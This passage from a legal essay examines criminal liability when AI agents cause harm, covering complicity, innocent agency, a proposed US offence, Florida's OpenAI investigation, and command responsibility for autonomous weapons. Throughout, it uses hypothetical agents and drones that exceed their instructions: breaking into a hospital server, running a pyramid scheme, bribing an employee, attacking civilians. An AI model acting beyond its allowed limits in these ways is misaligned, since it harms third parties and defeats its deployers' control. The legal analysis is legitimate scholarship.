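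The rule for developers seems to go further than recklessness, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. It also concerns what an agent can do rather than what it tends to do. By late 2026, the developer of almost any leading model knows that the model can hack, so a trial would mostly be about whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. The developer in the hospital case published its test results, which helps its defense. But if a customer could remove human approval with a single setting, a prosecutor might argue that the developer should have made the agent refuse to run without approval, or at least cut it off from outside systems.

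Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would face a harder version of this problem. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, as 葉 notes, and the developer can't restore them. A court would have to decide whether releasing the weights was itself unreasonable. The bill could discourage such releases even when the developer doesn't want to help hackers.

Bailey doubts that changing the CFAA would necessarily help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Congress could meet part of that objection by writing an offence that doesn't mention AI, such as recklessly causing unauthorised access that results in serious damage. It would apply equally to an AI agent and to a computer worm that escaped from a laboratory. Requiring serious damage would protect people whose badly configured software merely connects to the wrong computer.

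The bill's supporters have said less about punishment. Murphy said that executives could face prison if their companies' products cause harm, but 葉's summary gives no maximum sentence. According to the summary, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could act against operators and developers, including for attempts and conspiracies. States don't normally prosecute federal crimes, so they would presumably bring civil suits.

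Hawley's position is at odds with much of his party. Roll Call reports that other Republicans at the hearing emphasised competition with China, while President Trump had just obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI executives, which he called "morally binding". As of early December, there was no public sign that either chamber had passed the bill. Even if it becomes law, prosecutors couldn't use its new offences against anyone for the Hugging Face attack, because the US Constitution bars Congress from criminalising conduct retroactively.

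## Can a person be an accomplice to a machine?

Hacking charges mostly fail against the deployer in the hospital case because it never meant to enter the hospital's server. A prosecutor might instead try to hold the deployer responsible for what its agent did, much as a court can convict a lookout of robbery even though he never went into the bank. Lawyers call this complicity, or liability for helping or encouraging another person's crime.

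A person can be guilty as an accomplice only if somebody else committed a crime. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the leading English judgment on the subject, the UK Supreme Court explained that an accomplice is guilty of the same offence as the person who carries it out because, by encouraging or assisting the act, he shares the blame for it. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus driver reversed on his conductor's signals and hit two pedestrians, one of whom died. Magistrates acquitted the driver of careless driving because he had reasonably relied on the signals. An appeal court then quashed the conductor's conviction for aiding careless driving because the driver had not committed that offence.

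A person can't be an accomplice to an AI agent, because the prosecutor has to prove that someone else committed the crime, and an agent can't commit one when the law doesn't recognise it as a person. The *Model Penal Code* refers to an accomplice "of another person". That other person needn't be in court, and may be dead, abroad or acquitted by another jury. A charge of conspiring with the agent fails similarly, because conspiracy requires an agreement with somebody.

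Even if courts could convict agents, the deployer probably wouldn't be an accomplice. Under the code, an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. In England, an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the offence and know the facts that make it criminal. The deployer gave its agent a task and a network connection and left it unsupervised. All of this helped the agent reach the hospital, but the deployer did it to get a client's backups restored.

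### Innocent agency

A different rule, called innocent agency, applies to people who commit crimes through someone blameless. They count as having committed the crime personally, so the prosecutor doesn't need to prove that anyone else was guilty. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a bottle of laudanum to the woman nursing her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, although the nurse didn't know about the deception and the mother hadn't planned for the boy to give the dose.

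Section 2.06(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code* applies the rule to anyone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the criminal act. An AI agent fits that description well, except that it isn't a "person" under the code. Courts are supposed to interpret criminal statutes narrowly, so a judge would have good reason not to read the word to include software.

The federal version, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), avoids this difficulty because it doesn't specify who or what must do the act. It punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he or another did it directly.

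A prosecutor may not need the doctrine of innocent agency, because if the AI agent is simply a tool, the deployer acted through it. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a Californian whose tools had been stolen rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage door. While he was out, it shot a 16-year-old boy in the face. The Supreme Court of California upheld his conviction for assault with a deadly weapon, remarking that such devices are "without mercy or discretion". An AI agent has some discretion, but that only makes it less predictable than the pistol. The more important difference is that Ceballos meant his device to shoot people.

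For most offences it makes little difference whether a court calls the agent a tool or an innocent actor. It may matter when an offence requires a person to do something specific, such as drive. In *R v Millward* (1994), an employer sent a worker onto the road with a tractor and a trailer whose hitch was badly maintained. The trailer broke loose and killed somebody in a passing car. The jury acquitted the worker of causing death by reckless driving but convicted the employer of procuring the offence. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because the worker had done the prohibited act, even if he wasn't to blame, and the employer had the guilty mind.

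Millward resembles the deployer, because he put a blameless actor in charge of equipment he had reason to distrust. But the case against him depended on a human driver. If an agent had been steering the tractor, his lawyer could have argued that nobody drove it.

On either view, the deployer must have the mental state that the crime requires. Section 2.06(2)(a) applies only to someone "acting with the kind of culpability that is sufficient" for the offence. Recklessness about the patient's death is therefore enough for reckless manslaughter, but recklessness about entering a server isn't enough for an offence that requires intentional access. Section 2(b) would overcome the objection that the agent, not the deployer, "accessed" the hospital's computer, but because it applies only to someone who acts "willfully", it wouldn't make the deployer's state of mind any easier to prove.

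### When a human partner goes too far

When people commit a crime together, one of them sometimes commits a further crime that the others had not agreed to. Judges have argued for centuries about whether the others are guilty of that crime too.

According to *Jogee*, the eighteenth-century writer Michael Foster thought that a man who advised a robbery was also guilty of murder if the robber killed the victim and the killing was a probable consequence of the advice. Nineteenth-century courts required more than a probable consequence. In *R v Collison* (1831), two men went out at night to steal apples, and one of them attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury that the other man was guilty of the attack only if both had set out intending to resist capture with extreme violence.

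In *Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen* (1985), three men with knives forced their way into a Hong Kong flat to rob the occupants, and one or more of them stabbed a man to death. The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard final appeals from Hong Kong, held that anyone who joins in one crime is also guilty of a partner's further crime if he foresaw that it might happen and carried on, even if he didn't want it to. English courts followed this rule for about thirty years. Under it, a deployer that had read about its agent's break-ins would have found it very hard to defend itself if the agent had been a human partner in a criminal plan.

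In *Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court abandoned the rule. At a house in Leicester in June 2011, a man named Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and stabbed a man named Fyfe in the hallway, while Ameen Jogee waved a bottle and shouted encouragement. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm.

In R v Jogee, the UK Supreme Court held that the Privy Council was wrong in 1985 to treat foresight as equivalent to intention. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the further crime. His intention can be conditional, as when bank robbers hope not to use their guns but mean to shoot if they meet resistance. A jury may infer that intention from what he foresaw, but it doesn't have to. At his retrial, a jury acquitted Jogee of murder and convicted him of manslaughter.

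Six months later, the High Court of Australia kept the old rule in *Miller v The Queen* (2016). A group of men returned to an Adelaide street to continue a quarrel, and one of them fatally stabbed a resident. The court held that the others could be guilty of murder if they had joined in the assault foreseeing that one of the group might commit murder. It still sent their cases back, because the lower court hadn't properly reviewed the evidence of how drunk they were.

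The High Court of Australia took an example from the legal scholar J. C. Smith. A man knows that his partner has a weapon and will use it if necessary. He says "I do not agree to your using that weapon" and goes ahead with the crime anyway. Under *Jogee* he would probably not be guilty of murder, because he didn't intend his partner to use the weapon even if the need arose. The High Court saw no obvious reason why he should escape liability. In the hospital case, the deployer's instruction to "touch nothing else" is a similar disclaimer from someone who knew it might not work.

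But the court also accepted that a defendant isn't guilty if he thought of the further crime and dismissed it as a negligible risk. If the rate is 3 incidents in 100,000 tasks, a deployer might persuade a jury that it had dismissed the risk as negligible.

Justice Gageler, one of the judges in the Australian case, criticised the decision and wanted to abolish the rule. The University of Melbourne's *Miller v The Queen; Smith v The Queen; Presley v DPP (SA)* quotes his view that the rule's problem was "one of over-criminalisation". Krebs (2017), in *Accessory liability*, complains that the majority did little more than repeat familiar arguments and relied on policy.

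Under US federal law, a conspirator is guilty of any reasonably foreseeable crime that a partner commits to further the conspiracy, even if the conspirator did not foresee it. The rule comes from *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), in which two brothers conspired to break the liquor tax laws. Daniel was in prison for at least part of the time that Walter was committing the offences, but the US Supreme Court upheld Daniel's convictions for them. The *Model Penal Code* rejects this rule.

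California has moved in the opposite direction for murder. Its courts used to convict an accomplice of any crime that was a natural and probable consequence of the one he had helped with. Since 2019, under Senate Bill 1437, an accomplice must normally have acted with malice himself to be guilty of murder. Someone who plays a major part in a robbery or similar felony with reckless indifference to human life can still be guilty of murder if somebody dies. The older doctrine still applies to many other offences.

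International judges developed their own version in *Tadić* (1999), at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić belonged to an armed group that attacked the Bosnian village of Jaskići in 1992, leaving five men dead. The trial judges acquitted him of those killings because nothing showed that he had taken part in them. The appeal judges convicted him because he had joined a plan to drive non-Serbs out of the region by force, had been aware that killings might follow and had willingly taken that risk. They called this an extended form of joint criminal enterprise. In 2010 judges at the Khmer Rouge tribunal in Cambodia refused to apply it, finding too little support for it in earlier international law. (Superiors who fail to control their troops are liable under separate rules.)

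| Rule | State of mind about the further crime | Effect of telling the partner not to commit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Chan Wing-Siu* | Foresaw it as a possibility | None, if the defendant still foresaw it |
| *Jogee* | Intended to assist or encourage it, at least conditionally | Good evidence that he didn't intend it |
| *Miller* | Foresaw it as a possibility and didn't dismiss it as negligible | None, if the defendant still foresaw it |
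| *Pinkerton* | None, if the crime was reasonably foreseeable | Little, if the crime still furthered the conspiracy |
| California, for murder | Malice, or reckless indifference in some felonies | Helpful to the defence, but not decisive |
| *Tadić* | Was aware that it might happen and willingly took the risk | Little, if he went ahead anyway |

### Should foreseeing overreach be enough?

None of these rules applies directly to the deployer, because they all concern people who set out to commit a crime or at least joined in one, and restoring a client's backups isn't a crime. But legislators could decide to hold anyone who foresees an agent's overreach liable for it, as a partner in a crime would be, and the courts' arguments offer some guidance on how far that would be fair.

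One argument for the foresight rule is that the accomplice had time to think. Lord Hutton, in a 1997 House of Lords decision that *Jogee* overturned, pointed out that a gunman confronted by a guard has to decide in an instant, whereas his accomplice chose calmly to join the robbery. The UK Supreme Court replied that the gunman had also chosen earlier to bring a gun, and that many accomplices are young people who get caught up in a sudden fight. That reply doesn't help a company that read a test report and later changed a setting, so the argument is stronger against such a company than against most human accomplices.

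Smith's example also applies when the partner is a machine. A person who forbids his partner to do something, while expecting that it may happen anyway, shouldn't be able to rely entirely on having forbidden it.

Other arguments for the rule apply poorly to AI agents. Courts in both countries have worried about proof. The High Court of Australia observed that when a group attacks somebody, it is often impossible to establish who did what. But an agent's logs may record every command it ran. Prosecutors can't learn from the logs what the deployer intended, but most careless deployers have no hidden intention to prove.

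Lord Steyn, in the same 1997 case, defended the rule because joint crimes "only too readily escalate" into worse ones. Agents can also go further than anyone planned. But society loses nothing when a rule deters people from armed robbery, whereas deterring them from every task in which they could foresee an agent overreaching would stop a great deal of useful work. I think this is the biggest difference between the two situations. The foresight rule doesn't test whether the risk was justified, because a robber can't justify his, but a deployer doing lawful work needs that test, which recklessness includes.

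The argument against convicting on foresight alone also changes when the partner is a machine. The UK Supreme Court thought it anomalous to convict an accomplice of murder on less fault than the killer's own conviction required. An AI agent has no guilt to compare with the deployer's, but the same unfairness would arise between the deployer and a human hacker. If foresight were enough for unauthorised access, the deployer would be guilty with less fault than the hacker needs.

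The judges in *Jogee* could narrow accomplice liability for murder, though, because manslaughter remained. Someone who joins an unlawful attack is guilty of manslaughter if the victim dies and a reasonable person would have recognised a risk of some harm. An English prosecutor couldn't use that rule against the deployer, whose task was lawful, and would have to prove gross negligence, including an obvious risk of death. Rejecting foresight as sufficient for guilt therefore leaves more deaths unpunished when the partner is an AI agent than when it is a person.

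Those differences favour creating a separate offence of unreasonably releasing a dangerous agent over treating its deployer as a hacker. The offence's name would describe what the deployer did, and the court could consider whether the risk was worth taking.

A user who starts with a criminal plan deserves less sympathy. Suppose he tells an agent to steal a hospital's records, and the agent also shuts down a system that monitors patients, one of whom dies. Krook, citing *Chan Wing-Siu*, would ask whether the user foresaw the further crime as possible, but English courts have not used that test since 2016. They would more likely treat the agent as his means of breaking in. The attempted theft was already unlawful, so he could be guilty of manslaughter if any reasonable person would have seen that the attempt might physically harm somebody.

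### When the user is the criminal

Complicity works more normally when a human commits the crime with help from a developer's system. The developer could then have assisted a guilty person, so the dispute is over whether the developer meant to.

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the buyer in a small drug deal ran off with the marijuana, and one of the sellers' group fired a gun. Federal law punishes using a gun in a drug deal as a separate crime. The US Supreme Court held that someone who helped with the deal was an accomplice to that crime only if he knew about the gun early enough to walk away. A developer who knows only in general that some customers are violent knows far less than that.

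The US Supreme Court applied similar principles to large companies in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously held that this wasn't aiding and abetting, because the companies had treated the group's supporters much like other users and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

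*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) was also a civil case. Mexico alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court, again unanimous, held that Mexico had alleged indifference to those sales but not the kind of deliberate help that aiding and abetting requires. Mexico also did not identify particular illegal sales that the gun makers had assisted.

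Neither case binds a criminal court on the facts, but both drew on criminal principles, and a prosecutor has a heavier burden of proof than Mexico had. They would do little to protect a developer that knowingly helped a particular criminal customer. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and encouraged him with discounts. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conspiracy conviction. A developer whose staff saw that a customer was running an extortion scheme, and who sold him more capacity for it, would be in a similar position.

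English law also makes it an offence, under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, to do something capable of helping with a crime while believing that the crime will be committed and that what one does will help. The developer doesn't have to want the crime to happen. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may well believe that some of them will use its system for fraud. It could argue that it had no particular offence in mind, and the Act also excuses people who acted reasonably in the circumstances as they believed them to be.

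Section 2.06(4) of the *Model Penal Code* makes complicity easier to prove when the crime involves a result, such as death. The accomplice must intend to help with the dangerous conduct, but his fault about the result need only be what the offence requires. Alaska's Court of Appeals applied a similar principle in *Riley v. State* (2002), where Riley and another man fired into a crowd of young people and seriously wounded two of them. Nobody could establish whose bullets had hit the victims, but Riley could still be an accomplice to recklessly causing the injuries because he had deliberately joined in the shooting.

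Section 2.06(4) could matter in the hospital case, where the deployer's managers would be the main offenders. Suppose a consultant had helped them disable the approval step, and they were all aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death. Because he intended to help with the dangerous conduct, he could be guilty of reckless manslaughter even though he didn't want anyone to die. The section would not make a developer an accomplice if it did not intend to assist the conduct.

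### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI is testing how far complicity extends. On April 17, 2025, a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and wounded several others. A year later, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT what type of gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

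*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) bases the theory on Florida law, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. Newsday quotes him acknowledging that ChatGPT "is not a person", but he said this did not end his prosecutors' duty to investigate.

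Comparing ChatGPT to a person is less damaging to OpenAI than it sounds, because Florida requires an accomplice to intend that the crime happen. A shop assistant who answers a customer's questions about ammunition is guilty of murder only if he understood what it was for and meant to help. ChatGPT's replies might show that the user's purpose was obvious from the conversation. But to convict OpenAI, a court would have to attribute a guilty state of mind to the company, and no employee is known to have read the conversation before the shooting.

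The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors are looking for a person at OpenAI who may be criminally responsible. They asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, and for charts of its managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. These could show that someone at OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate. That might support an allegation of negligence or recklessness, but it would not by itself show an intention to help with a murder.

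Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy, denied responsibility and said it had shared information with law enforcement on its own initiative.

Uthmeier then sued OpenAI on June 1, and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) describes a further filing in that case in late September. Earlier that month, WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reported that he would push for laws imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. He may want a new offence because he doubts that the existing one is enough. By early December 2026, no charges against OpenAI were publicly known.

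### People who work for an agent

An agent can also recruit people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents post jobs for humans, whom he calls taskers. One post asked someone to meet the user at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. An agent could just as easily split a crime into errands that each look harmless. In Krook's example, different taskers rent storage space, buy a backpack and book tickets to a sporting event, and none of them knows they are preparing a terrorist attack.

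A tasker who doesn't know is normally innocent. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), which both Krook and *Jogee* cite, a builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum. Two of the solicitors who handled the sale didn't know about the extra payment, so they weren't guilty of helping him. A tasker who suspects the truth and deliberately doesn't ask has a weaker defence, because a court may infer knowledge from wilful blindness.

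The person behind an agent can be easier to prosecute if the agent hires a human. If the maintenance agent had paid a technician to plug a device into the hospital's server, assuring him that the hospital had agreed, the technician would clearly be an innocent person within the wording of section 2.06(2)(a). The prosecutor would still have to prove that the deployer caused him to act and had the mental element of the offence.

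Krook considers five scenarios, each with four participants: the user, the agent, the developer and the tasker. Of the twenty outcomes, he counts one in which the participant is clearly liable, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is. Five of the outcomes concern the agent, which can't be liable in any scenario, and if one participant in a crime is guilty, the innocence of the other three doesn't create a gap.

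In his most worrying scenario, an agent with a lawful goal turns to crime. A user tells the agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with the help of hired people. A developer that had seen its agent do this in tests couldn't claim to be surprised, but a prosecutor would still have to find an offence for which foresight was enough.

Even a tasker who knows the agent's plan may not be an accomplice. Suppose the maintenance agent, acting against its instructions, offers a hospital employee money for a password and tells him it is for entering the server. He sends the password. If the agent could not have got in without it, a prosecutor can argue that the employee caused the break-in and committed the offence through the agent. But if the agent would have found another way in, the employee only helped. Helping a human hacker would make him an accomplice, because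 an accomplice's help needn't change the outcome. With an agent whose deployer is innocent, nobody has committed a crime for him to be an accomplice to, and the prosecutor would need a separate offence, such as trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud.

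## Are people who deploy autonomous weapons responsible as commanders are for troops?

Accomplice liability usually fails against people who release AI agents because an accomplice must intend to help with a crime. But under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, a commander who fails to prevent or punish her troops' crimes can be guilty of them even if she never wanted them to happen. Some lawyers therefore hope to apply this doctrine to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input once activated.

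The doctrine applies only to war crimes and other international crimes, so it doesn't cover the hospital case. In a military version of that case, a colonel sends out an autonomous drone to destroy tanks in a marked area and nothing else. She has read trial results showing that the drone sometimes leaves its area and attacks other vehicles. This time it leaves the area and destroys a bus full of civilians.

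### From Yamashita to Čelebići

*Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Zamani, 2025) traces the modern doctrine of command responsibility to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops killed tens of thousands of civilians in the Philippines. The prosecutors had no proof that he ordered the killings. His lawyers said that American attacks had cut his communications, so he neither knew about the crimes nor could have stopped them. A US military commission sentenced him to death, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. It held that a commander must take the measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the United States was punishing Yamashita for lacking control over his army after wrecking that control itself.

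The case left it unclear how much a commander had to know. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, was more precise. Under article 86, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew about it, or had information that should have led them to conclude it was happening or going to happen, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 87 requires states to make their commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by the people under their control.

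The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia clarified command responsibility in a case about Čelebići, a Bosnian prison camp where guards murdered and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated forces in the area but had no power over the guards. In the 2001 appeal, the judges held that customary law requires effective control (Saxon, 2016, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*). Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish the crimes, so influence alone is not enough.

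The appeal judges also said that general information can give a commander reason to know about a crime, even if he can't tell from it which soldier will attack whom. A report that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission, can be enough.

The same tribunal later dealt with a case much like overreach. In December 1991, General Pavle Strugar ordered an attack on a hill above Dubrovnik, and his gunners also shelled the city's Old Town. His forces had shelled the Old Town in the previous two months despite orders not to. In 2008, the appeal judges held that this history gave Strugar reason to know, before the attack, that his forces might do so again. If the colonel's drone were a unit of gunners, its trial results would give her much the same reason to know that it might exceed its instructions.

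### What a prosecutor has to prove

At the International Criminal Court (ICC), article 28 of the Rome Statute sets separate rules for military commanders and civilian superiors.

| Element | Military commander | Civilian superior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subordinates' crime | Forces under her command or authority committed it | Subordinates under her authority committed it |
| Effective control | She could have prevented or repressed the crime, or reported it to the authorities | The same, and the crime concerned activities within her responsibility and control |
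| Knowledge | She knew or should have known | She knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crime |
| Failure to act | She did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power | The same |

The crime must also have resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

The military standard of knowledge is a form of negligence. If the colonel had left the trial report unopened on her desk, a court could still find that she should have known what was in it. A civilian who runs a firm that operates drones for the army would have a better defence, because she is responsible only if she had clear information and consciously disregarded it. The usual justification is that an officer commands armed people under military discipline and has wide powers to find out what they are doing. Most people who build autonomous weapons are civilians, so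 the military standard wouldn't normally apply to them.

The last element became harder to prove in 2018. Jean-Pierre Bemba had sent his Congolese militia into the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 to support its president. His troops murdered, raped and looted. The ICC's trial judges convicted him as their commander in 2016 and sentenced him to eighteen years. Two years later, the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, mainly because the trial judges had made serious errors in deciding that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

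Bemba had ordered inquiries and put seven soldiers on trial for looting. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country. It held that a commander doesn't have to take every conceivable measure and may consider how a measure would affect military operations. Judges must not rely on hindsight and must identify what the commander should have done.

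This would help a colonel who had responded to the trial results, perhaps by limiting the drone to a smaller area and asking for a repair. It would help much less if she had done nothing. The drone was in her own hangar, not across a border as Bemba's troops were. A prosecutor could easily list what she should have done: ground the drone, shorten its flights or require a person to approve each strike.

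### Is a weapon a subordinate?

The prosecutor's case against the colonel looks strong on knowledge and failure to act, but article 28 also requires a subordinate who committed a crime. Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

The trial judges in Bemba listed signs of effective control, including the power to give orders and have them obeyed, to promote and discipline soldiers, and to send them into battle and withdraw them. According to Spadaro, the legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias think these signs largely apply to autonomous weapons, because a commander can direct, restrict, withdraw or replace them. Spadaro replies that commanders can do the same with every weapon, including missiles, which nobody considers subordinates.

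She also argues that command is a relationship between people. An officer trains soldiers who have common sense and some morality and can be deterred by punishment. When an officer delegates authority to a soldier, the soldier takes on legal duties of his own, which a weapon can't do.

The part of this argument about common sense may not hold for long, because some AI agents can already apply a general instruction to an unfamiliar situation. The part about duties would still hold, because the laws of war bind people, and a more capable drone would have no legal duties unless states changed the law.

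Spadaro's second objection is that a drone cannot commit the crime itself. The Rome Statute's offence of attacking civilians requires somebody to direct the attack at them intentionally, and in law a drone has no intentions. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the physical act should be enough, since a commander can be liable for failing to stop a soldier who has an excuse, such as a serious mental illness. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have the required state of mind.

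A stronger answer is that a mentally ill soldier may still have meant to shoot civilians, so a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank is better compared to a healthy soldier who makes the same honest mistake. That soldier has committed no war crime, so his commander is not responsible for one. If the physical act were enough for drones alone, the colonel would be guilty when a drone made this mistake but not when one of her soldiers did.

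Spadaro also points out that a commander can't punish a weapon or send it to a court. She concludes that a commander and a weapon can't be superior and subordinate, because two of a superior's three duties would be impossible to perform. This argument is less convincing, because under the test she quotes from the Bemba trial, it is enough that the commander could do any of these: prevent the crimes, repress them, or refer them to the authorities. The colonel could have prevented the strike by leaving the drone in its hangar, and it is hard to see why being unable to put the drone on trial should excuse her failure to do so.

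### The proposal for "digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to treat military AI systems as "digital subordinates". They focus mainly on systems that recommend targets to people, rather than weapons that fire by themselves. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which they say Israel's military used in Gaza. They cite reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as possible militants, with an error rate of up to ten per cent. Analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify militants and says its systems only assist analysts.

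A commander traditionally has to train her subordinates, intervene to stop violations and discipline offenders. Scharf and Bazzy adapt each duty to AI. Training means designing, testing and updating the system so that it complies with the laws of war. Intervening requires monitoring the system and being able to override it. Discipline applies to the people responsible for the system. The commander must also actively look for problems and not accept the system's recommendations blindly. Because developers, procurement officers and operators each control part of the system, they could count as commanders too.

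Scharf and Bazzy's precautions are sensible, but their legal argument has several weak steps. They accept that AI lacks the capacity for agency or intent. A digital subordinate therefore can't commit a crime that requires intent, and article 28 of the Rome Statute applies only if a subordinate commits such a crime. If the human analysts who approve the targets commit one, their commander can already be liable for it, because the analysts are ordinary subordinates.

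Scharf and Bazzy are right that article 28 accepts negligence from a military commander, but her negligence concerns a crime that somebody else committed with the necessary intent. Without that other person, she could be guilty of a war crime even though nobody involved was more than careless. Spadaro objects to such reforms for this reason and quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it unjust to convict commanders for acts they can "neither predict nor punish". That is a good defence for an officer who received a faulty weapon without warning. The colonel was warned, so it would be less unfair to convict her of something, though not necessarily of a war crime.

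Treating developers as commanders stretches the doctrine further. A programmer who left the project two years before the attack can't withdraw the system or stop a strike, so she has no effective control. Because she is a civilian, prosecutors would probably also have to meet the stricter test of knowledge.

Scharf and Bazzy believe that judges can make these changes without new legislation. That seems unlikely at the ICC, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy. Whatever the article's exact scope, calling software a member of the "forces" would be a bold analogy.

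Their other proposal is to treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him of contributing to a group's crimes. But he knew that the fighters intended to commit crimes, and the rule requires a group of people with a common purpose. A drone is not such a group, and an army trying to destroy tanks has no criminal purpose, so the proposal has the same problem as ordinary complicity.

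### Can a commander plead that she had no control?

If a court did accept the drone as a subordinate, the colonel could argue that she never had effective control of it, because the trials showed that it doesn't always obey. This argument would make commanders safer from prosecution the more often their weapons disobeyed. Zamani thinks it would be nearly impossible to prove effective control over a weapon that receives no human input after activation.

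The defence can succeed with human troops, because an officer whose soldiers have mutinied may be unable to stop them even if she knows what they will do. Mutineers can act without her permission, but a drone flies only if somebody launches it, and the colonel decides where it flies and for how long. If she knows that she can't control it well in the air, she has a reason to keep it on the ground, and launching it anyway is evidence that she failed to take reasonable measures.

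The tribunals have required a commander to have effective control when the subordinate commits the crime, which complicates this answer. If the drone responds to a recall signal, the colonel still has some control when it heads for the bus, and the prosecutor can ask why nobody sent the signal. If nobody can recall it, she has no control by then. A court could look back to the launch, but she would be at fault then for sending the drone, not for failing to restrain somebody else, so direct liability for the attack describes her wrongdoing better.

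Zamani also doubts whether it is fair to say commanders "should have known" what a weapon would do when they lack the expertise to understand it. Whether it is fair depends on what they have to predict. An officer may not know how a neural network classifies vehicles, but she can understand a report that the drone leaves its area.

Better records would make such cases easier to judge, though they wouldn't make the drone follow its instructions more reliably. Zamani discusses Advance Control Directives, documents in which a commander sets out her legal and operational intent before an attack. The colonel's directive would help her by showing that she ordered strikes only on tanks, but if it also listed the drone's known faults, it would help the prosecutor.

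### When the operator commits the crime

Command responsibility applies in the normal way if a person misuses the weapon. Suppose a sergeant deliberately programs a drone to attack buses. He commits the war crime, using the drone as his weapon. His colonel is liable if she knew or should have known what he was doing, had the power to stop or report him, and failed to take reasonable measures to do so.

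Spadaro derives practical duties from this. A commander should make sure operators understand how the weapon works, how it fails and how to switch it off. She can limit where and when they use it, and she should obtain reports on its attacks so somebody can correct faults before the next one.

But the colonel is liable as a superior only if her subordinates committed a crime. If the sergeant programmed the drone correctly and it attacked the bus anyway, he probably committed no crime, in which case she isn't liable either. More autonomy can therefore make both an operator and his commander harder to convict, because the operator knows less about what the weapon will do.

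Spadaro expects this to be the usual outcome when a weapon malfunctions for the first time. After that, the operator and the commander are on notice, and the commander may have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed. Here the trial results gave that notice before the first real attack. But notice doesn't settle the sergeant's guilt, because many war crimes require knowledge that something will happen, and a warning that it may happen again falls short of that.

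### Is it a war crime to take the risk?

A prosecutor could instead charge the colonel with attacking civilians herself. The outcome would depend heavily on which law the court applied.

Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb commander whose troops shot and shelled residents of Sarajevo for nearly two years during the siege. In 2003, the trial judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, but that negligence is not enough.

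Article 30 of the Rome Statute is stricter. It requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A defendant must mean to cause a result such as death, or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, the ICC's appeal judges interpreted this phrase as virtual certainty in the case of Thomas Lubanga. The Katanga judgment also excluded *dolus eventualis*, the conditional intent of German and Italian law. Scharf and Bazzy nevertheless treat that judgment as a model of flexibility.

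| The colonel's state of mind about hitting civilians | Under *Galić* | Under the Rome Statute, as the ICC interprets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She wanted it | Enough | Enough |
| She was virtually certain of it | Enough | Enough |
| She was aware of a serious risk and took it without justification | Enough | Not enough |
| She should have noticed the risk but didn't | Not enough | Not enough |

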